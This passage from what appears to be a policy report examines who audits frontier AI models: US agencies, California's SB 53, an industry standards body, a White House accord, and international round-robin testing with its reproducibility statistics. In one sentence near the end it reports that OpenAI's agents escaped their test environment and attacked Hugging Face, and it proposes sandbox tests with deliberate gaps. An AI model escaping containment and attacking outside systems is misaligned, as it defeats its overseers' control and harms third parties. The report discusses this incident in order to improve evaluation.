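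Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress a finding to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders will see the bigger budget and not whether anyone has changed a result. Publishing at least the method and a summary of each test would make interference easier to notice.

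### California's "trust but verify"

California's SB 53 combines private and public checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the law's logic. The state trusts developers, who have most of the technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, but government bodies can check their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

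So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It requires them to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. The Carnegie report says California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It presents the law as a first step that will generate evidence for later policies. This is a sensible start when nobody knows which tests will work, but the evidence will be much less useful if only the developers have checked it.

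The report's own credits show how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves are not improper, and a long waiting period between industry and auditing jobs would keep many of the most qualified people out of auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently worked in industry could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it.

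### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The leading developers have been planning a fourth kind of assessor, an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body in July 2026. It would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

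The public part of this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with other companies on a standards body, and The Straits Times (2026) named Anthropic and Google as its partners in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cited The Information's report that the three companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies' plan didn't specify the body's enforcement powers.

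The missing oversight makes the comparison with FINRA misleading. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. Under the plan, the AI authority would have no such supervisor, and a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave and keep selling its models.

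The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of such a body would depend on its design. Important choices include whether membership is compulsory, who appoints the board, and whether the body can delay a release. A board made up mostly of the developers' executives will find it difficult to delay one of their products, however good the body's tests are.

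### The White House accord

While that plan was taking shape, the developers made a broader promise to the president. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
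2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

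Some dates for the accord were set in early December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire their external auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

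The four layers are a reasonable structure, similar to how banks check their own risks. The weak point is the order of the dates. If the auditors start before the control standards exist, they will have to decide for themselves what counts as a working control. The audit requirements are also so broad that one company could presumably meet the deadline by hiring a firm for a three-week test through an interface, while another gave its auditor staff interviews and internal records for six months. The results would have very different value. A simple improvement would be for each company to publish its auditor's name, the assurance level, and any access requests it refused.

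### Can the industry police itself?

Supporters of self-regulation argue that outsiders don't understand the technology well enough. Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The argument has some merit. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who says existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging whether developers' safeguards are adequate. Developers can also change their own rules in weeks, while Congress has yet to agree on any. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start".

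The difficulty of the technology is a good reason to involve the developers' experts, but it doesn't mean they should make the final decision. It could equally justify giving independent specialists more access or a public agency more money. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more funding and support.

The stronger objection is that a developer bears the full cost of delaying its model but only part of the harm if the model causes a disaster. Competitors who regulate each other may also be lenient, because each expects to need leniency later. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants strong legal liability as well as regulation.

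Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says that it leaves questions about frontier AI governance unanswered. The best argument for the accord is that it gets auditors into the companies before any law requires it. Its value will depend on what those auditors see and can say in public.

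### One body that both writes and runs the test

Even a public regulator can have a conflict of interest if it designs a test and then applies it. If a politically important company fails, the regulator could lower the pass mark or decide that some questions were unfair, and outsiders might never know. It could also tighten the test for a company the government dislikes. Staff at an honest regulator may still be slow to admit that a test they spent two years designing measures the wrong thing.

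This concern already applies to the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409, where one official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

One argument for letting the same agency write and run the tests is that the people who run tests are the first to notice their faults. If a model finds the answers online, the tester can fix the test the same week, whereas a separate standards committee might take a year. There may also be too few experts to staff two organisations. Combining the roles can work. NHTSA, for example, writes and enforces the American crash standards, and few people think it should stop doing either.

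However, NHTSA has constraints that an AI agency would probably lack. Its test limits are public, independent laboratories take the readings, and manufacturers can check the laboratories' work. Whether a head injury score exceeds the limit doesn't depend on who is president. Verdicts on AI systems involve far more judgement, so it matters more who makes them.

A regulator could keep most of the benefits of a combined agency without having one body run the whole process. The agency could write the test and correct it quickly, while an accredited assessor runs it and a separate panel hears appeals. The agency would have to publish any change to the scoring rules and apply it to every developer, including those that had already passed.

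The planned industry authority would write the standards and certified auditors would apply them, which formally separates the two roles. But developers would set up the authority, and it would decide who may audit them. An auditor who gave a developer a bad report might then worry about losing its certificate, so a public body should decide who gets and keeps one.

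## Getting the same result in different laboratories and countries

Two honest assessors with full access to the same model can still get different results. In measurement science, repeatability means that one laboratory gets the same result when it repeats a test within a short time, with the same procedure, staff, equipment and location (AgroParisTech, *Repeatability/Reproducibility*). Reproducibility means that different laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, get the same result. A regulator needs both to rely on a test report from another country.

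AI tests can give different results even when the same test is repeated. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a language model acting as a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it graded them again. The model was run at temperature 0, a setting that should remove randomness by making it always pick the most likely word. On another benchmark, researchers repeatedly compared the same two setups, and the measured difference typically varied by 14.4 percentage points from run to run.

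### One item, many laboratories

The usual way to measure reproducibility is a round robin, in which several laboratories test the same item. Stanford University (2026) describes one in chemistry, where four laboratories ran the same experiments on the same rhodium catalyst under protocols they had agreed beforehand. The ISO 5725 series of standards explains how to analyse such a study. As *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out, each result is the sum of three parts:

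$$Y_{ij}=\mu+L_i+E_{ij},\qquad \sigma_R^2=\sigma_L^2+\sigma_r^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $L_i$ is the bias of laboratory $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is the random error in its run $j$. The repeatability variance $\sigma_r^2$ comes from random error alone. The reproducibility variance $\sigma_R^2$ is the repeatability variance plus the variance between laboratories, $\sigma_L^2$.

Suppose three laboratories each test the same AI model twice. The first gets 90% and 92%, the second 84% and 86%, and the third 87% and 89%. The variance within each laboratory is 2. The three averages have a variance of 9, of which 1 comes from random error, so $\sigma_L^2$ is 8. Adding the variance within laboratories gives 10, so $\sigma_R$ is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 points. Two single results from different laboratories could easily differ by up to 8.8 points. With a pass mark of 88%, the model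 would pass both times in the first laboratory, fail both times in the second, and pass once and fail once in the third. Extra runs in one laboratory would not remove that laboratory's bias.

These standards do not fit every AI test. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. A percentage of correct answers roughly qualifies, but a verdict such as "harmful" does not. According to ANSI's catalogue entry, the basic method applies to standardised procedures that several laboratories use regularly, and assumes that results are roughly normally distributed. Few AI tests are that well established, and scores close to 100% are not normally distributed.

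### Freezing a model

Chemists can divide one batch of catalyst among four laboratories. The equivalent for an AI model is to fix everything that could change its answers:

- the exact version of the model, including its numerical precision, and the company that runs it
- the instructions, temperature and other settings for choosing words, and the token limit
- the scaffold, tools and network access
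- the test files, the scoring code and the version of any AI judge

Laboratories can fairly easily test the same open-weight model, because they can all download the same file. With a closed model, the developer would have to promise not to change the version until the last laboratory has finished. Even then, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from the international network of government AI institutes, warns that answers can vary at temperature 0 because of how a provider batches requests, and that a provider's configuration changes can degrade a model without an obvious effect on the overall score. Laboratories could catch some of these changes by running the same 50 control questions at the start and end of the study.

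### The first joint exercise

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B in a pilot just before the network's first meeting. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The scores come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, and the last row is calculated from them.

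| | GSM8K, first results | GSM8K, after corrections | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples for GSM8K and had it reason step by step, but their first results differed by up to 6.5 points. They shared their code and logs and found two causes: different token limits and different ways of extracting the final answer from the model's text. After they corrected for these, the scores from Singapore and the United States were only 0.2 points apart. Those two institutes had used the same eight examples and the British institute had not, which may be why the British score remained somewhat lower.

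The gap on SQuAD 2.0 came from deliberate choices. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two kept their instructions basic. Debugging could not remove the gap because the testers had put different amounts of effort into getting a good score. A protocol can prescribe the prompt or, as the institutes suggested, require testers to report the range of scores from several approaches.

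### Ten languages and two kinds of judge

The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and the other institutes marked the answers in languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own setups.

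Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. The AI judge was also less reliable in some languages: its ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. When the Japanese institute examined 400 answers from one model more closely, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of those. A laboratory that relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of about 10%, compared with about 20% for one that used people.

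Translation also changed some of the questions. In Malay, a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, which is a more innocent request. Canadian reviewers noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright infringement in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Two countries can therefore run the same test correctly and reach different verdicts because their laws differ.

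In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes asked for more detailed scoring rules. For a separate set of cybersecurity tests, they agreed on all the prompts before starting, which made the results quicker to review.

### Agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that, on average across nine languages, one agent behaved safely on 46% of tasks involving fraud or sensitive information and another on 23%. Depending on the language, one AI judge's ratings differed from human ratings on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a difference of 2 percentage points was about three tasks.

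The cybersecurity part was closer to a round robin. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models with the same initial settings, including ten tries per task, and then changed one setting at a time. Higher temperatures made one model significantly worse but hardly affected the other. The researchers suspected that the second model's other settings had limited how random its answers could become. A protocol that specifies only the temperature therefore omits other settings that may affect the results.

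They also found a task that told agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. If every laboratory used the same faulty task, their results might agree closely and still be wrong.

These exercises show less about reproducibility than the number of participants suggests. An institute that only marks answers can check another laboratory's judgement but not how that laboratory ran the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the roles of all ten members in the three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from marking answers to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

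### What the network agreed

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should:

- decide what a test is for before designing or running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set it up accordingly
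- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short
- describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- report the uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

These principles are sensible, but the network did not say how many runs a test needs or how large a difference between laboratories is acceptable. So two laboratories could follow all eight and still get results as far apart as those on SQuAD 2.0.

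The members also listed five open questions: whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritise on a small budget, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems as well as models.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three institutes have since proposed. France would start with the decision a test is meant to inform and run quick tests first. Canada favours openness, except about details that could help an attacker, such as biological or cyber datasets. Singapore recommends realistic test environments and scoring by a combination of rules, AI judges and people. None of the proposals focuses on report templates, although a regulator reading foreign reports would benefit greatly from finding the same facts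 in the same place.

### What Inspect standardises

Shared software can prevent some of the differences the pilot found. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its toolkit for testing models, as open-source software in May 2024. Testers use it to write a test as a series of steps, run it on different models, score the answers and keep detailed logs. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect.

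| Part of the test | What Inspect makes uniform | What the tester still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The format of questions, steps and tool calls | Which tasks represent the risk |
| Model | How the software sends requests | The version, provider, scaffold, settings and token limit |
| Scoring | How the code applies a scoring rule | The rule, the judge and how to count refusals |
| Logs | What the software records and in what format | Who reads the logs and how much to publish |
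| Environment | Tools for isolating an agent | The machines, network access and level of containment |

Laboratories that use different software can at least report their results in a common format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes one such format, EveryEvalEver. The researchers behind the format found perplexity scores reported in three different units: per token, per word and per byte. They also repeated some tests from HELM, a public leaderboard, and most of their results were close to the official ones, so results can be reproduced for at least some established benchmarks.

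### Accepting another country's report

Mutual recognition means that one jurisdiction accepts test reports from another. Under a 1998 agreement, for example, approved American laboratories can test some telecoms equipment against European rules, and approved European laboratories can test it against American rules. The two sides don't need the same rules, but each has to trust the other's laboratories to test against its rules properly. For AI, mutual recognition would require three things.

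The first is equivalent methods. Regulators would need a round robin to find out how much results normally differ between laboratories. They could then accept a foreign score that is well above the pass mark and repeat the test if the score is close to the mark.

They would also need accreditation they trust. The organisers of a proficiency test can check a laboratory by sending it a model with known weaknesses, perhaps ones they planted, and seeing whether the laboratory finds them. Such tests assess the laboratory, whereas an ISO 5725 study assesses the method.

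The third requirement is secure sharing. A full report on biological weapons could help an attacker, and sending secret test questions abroad makes a leak more likely. The receiving regulator could instead send experts to read the report where it is held, but this only works between governments that trust each other.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests that regulators start by agreeing only on the minimum contents of a report: the model version, the testers' access, the elicitation methods, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether a European test meets Japan's threshold. This is more realistic for now because it doesn't require countries to agree on how safe a model must be. However, Christoph expects some countries with their own AI industries to prefer national systems even if these cost more.

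### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese developer with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it as a chatbot in the EU, California and China. The developer would have to evaluate the model under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, publish and follow a safety framework under California's SB 53, and meet China's numerical pass marks to register the service.

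| Evidence | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of training compute | Useful | Useful, but the rules may count synthetic data differently | Not needed for the pass marks |
| Tests of biological and cyber capabilities | Useful | Useful as proof that the developer followed its framework | Little use, since no pass mark covers them |
| Evidence that the weights are secure | Useful | Useful | Little use for the pass marks |
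| Answers to questions about privacy and discrimination | Some use | Little use, since the law concerns catastrophic risks | Useful if the questions fit the Chinese standard |
| Answers to questions about Chinese politics | Little use | Little use | Necessary |

The developer could use most of the same technical evidence in the EU and California. It would still have to add tests for harmful manipulation, which is on the EU's list of risks, and for crimes the model might commit on its own, which are on California's list. A favourable assessment in the EU would not prove compliance in California, because compliance there depends on whether the developer kept its own promises.

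China could reuse much less. Its officials could apply their own rules to stored answers, but a factual answer about a political protest might pass in Europe and fail in China. The developer would probably also use different filters in China, and results from one filtered version would be weak evidence of how often the other refuses. Tests of the underlying model's capabilities would still apply if the weights were the same. But American or European officials might not trust a Chinese laboratory's biological tests, and would be unlikely to want to send their own to Beijing.

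### Keeping a test up to date

Readers can reuse a report only if they know exactly which test produced it. NAAIMES recommends numbering tests like software. Version 2.0.0 would have a significantly different design from version 1.0.0, version 1.1.0 would contain additions or adjustments, and version 1.0.1 would only correct a bug. Each version should have a date. Bug fixes can still change scores substantially. Singapore's score in the pilot rose by 6.3 points after the corrections, so even a small change needs a comparison run.

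In a comparison run, laboratories test the same frozen models on the old and new versions. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on the old version and 60%, 72% and 85% on the new one. The best straight line through these results is

$$s_{\text{new}}\approx1.25\,s_{\text{old}}-27.7$$

so an old pass mark of 88% becomes about 82%. Simply subtracting the average drop of 7.7 points would give about 80%, which is too lenient. A regulator would want many more than three models, including some close to the pass mark. Open-weight models are especially useful for this because laboratories can keep them after their developers have moved on.

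A test also needs an expiry date. A regulator could review each test every six months and withdraw it sooner if the questions leak or the best models all get nearly full marks. Expiry should not automatically cancel old results, since a model that failed for giving dangerous advice doesn't become safe when the test expires.

Incident reports can show what the next version should include. For example, after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, testers could build an isolated environment with a deliberate gap and count how often agents use it. Christoph points out that aviation and drug regulators already use incident data to adjust their tests. In February 2026, AI had no industry-wide system for this, and he wanted the EU AI Office to publish common incident categories by the end of the year. Incident reports are less useful for disasters that haven't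 happened, so experts would still have to write tests for those.

### Stable rules and short-lived tests

Some tests become obsolete faster than regulators can write rules. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. The first European AI standard took more than three years from the Commission's original request to legal effect. A standard on that schedule that adopted Tier 4 at launch would have taken effect about two years after the test stopped being useful.

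Some saturated tests are still useful. A refusal test on which every good model scores 99% can still catch a bad model. A saturated test can also help check laboratories. The institutes knew that GSM8K was probably saturated when they chose it for the pilot, and it still exposed the errors in their setups. Saturation is a bigger problem for capability thresholds. A rule requiring stronger safeguards for any model that reached 50% on Tier 4 would have covered no model in July 2025. Once all the leading models had passed 50%, the rule could no longer have shown which of them needed the strongest safeguards.

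Developers still need stable rules, because they plan training runs months ahead and need to know which tests their models will face. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare models over time. The best compromise is probably to set out the duty and the property to be measured in the law, and list the approved tests in a separate document that is updated on a fixed schedule. A developer that has already started testing could finish with the old version unless the regulator finds a serious fault in it. Work on a replacement would have to begin as soon as a test is approved, since waiting until the best models reach 90% would leave very little time.
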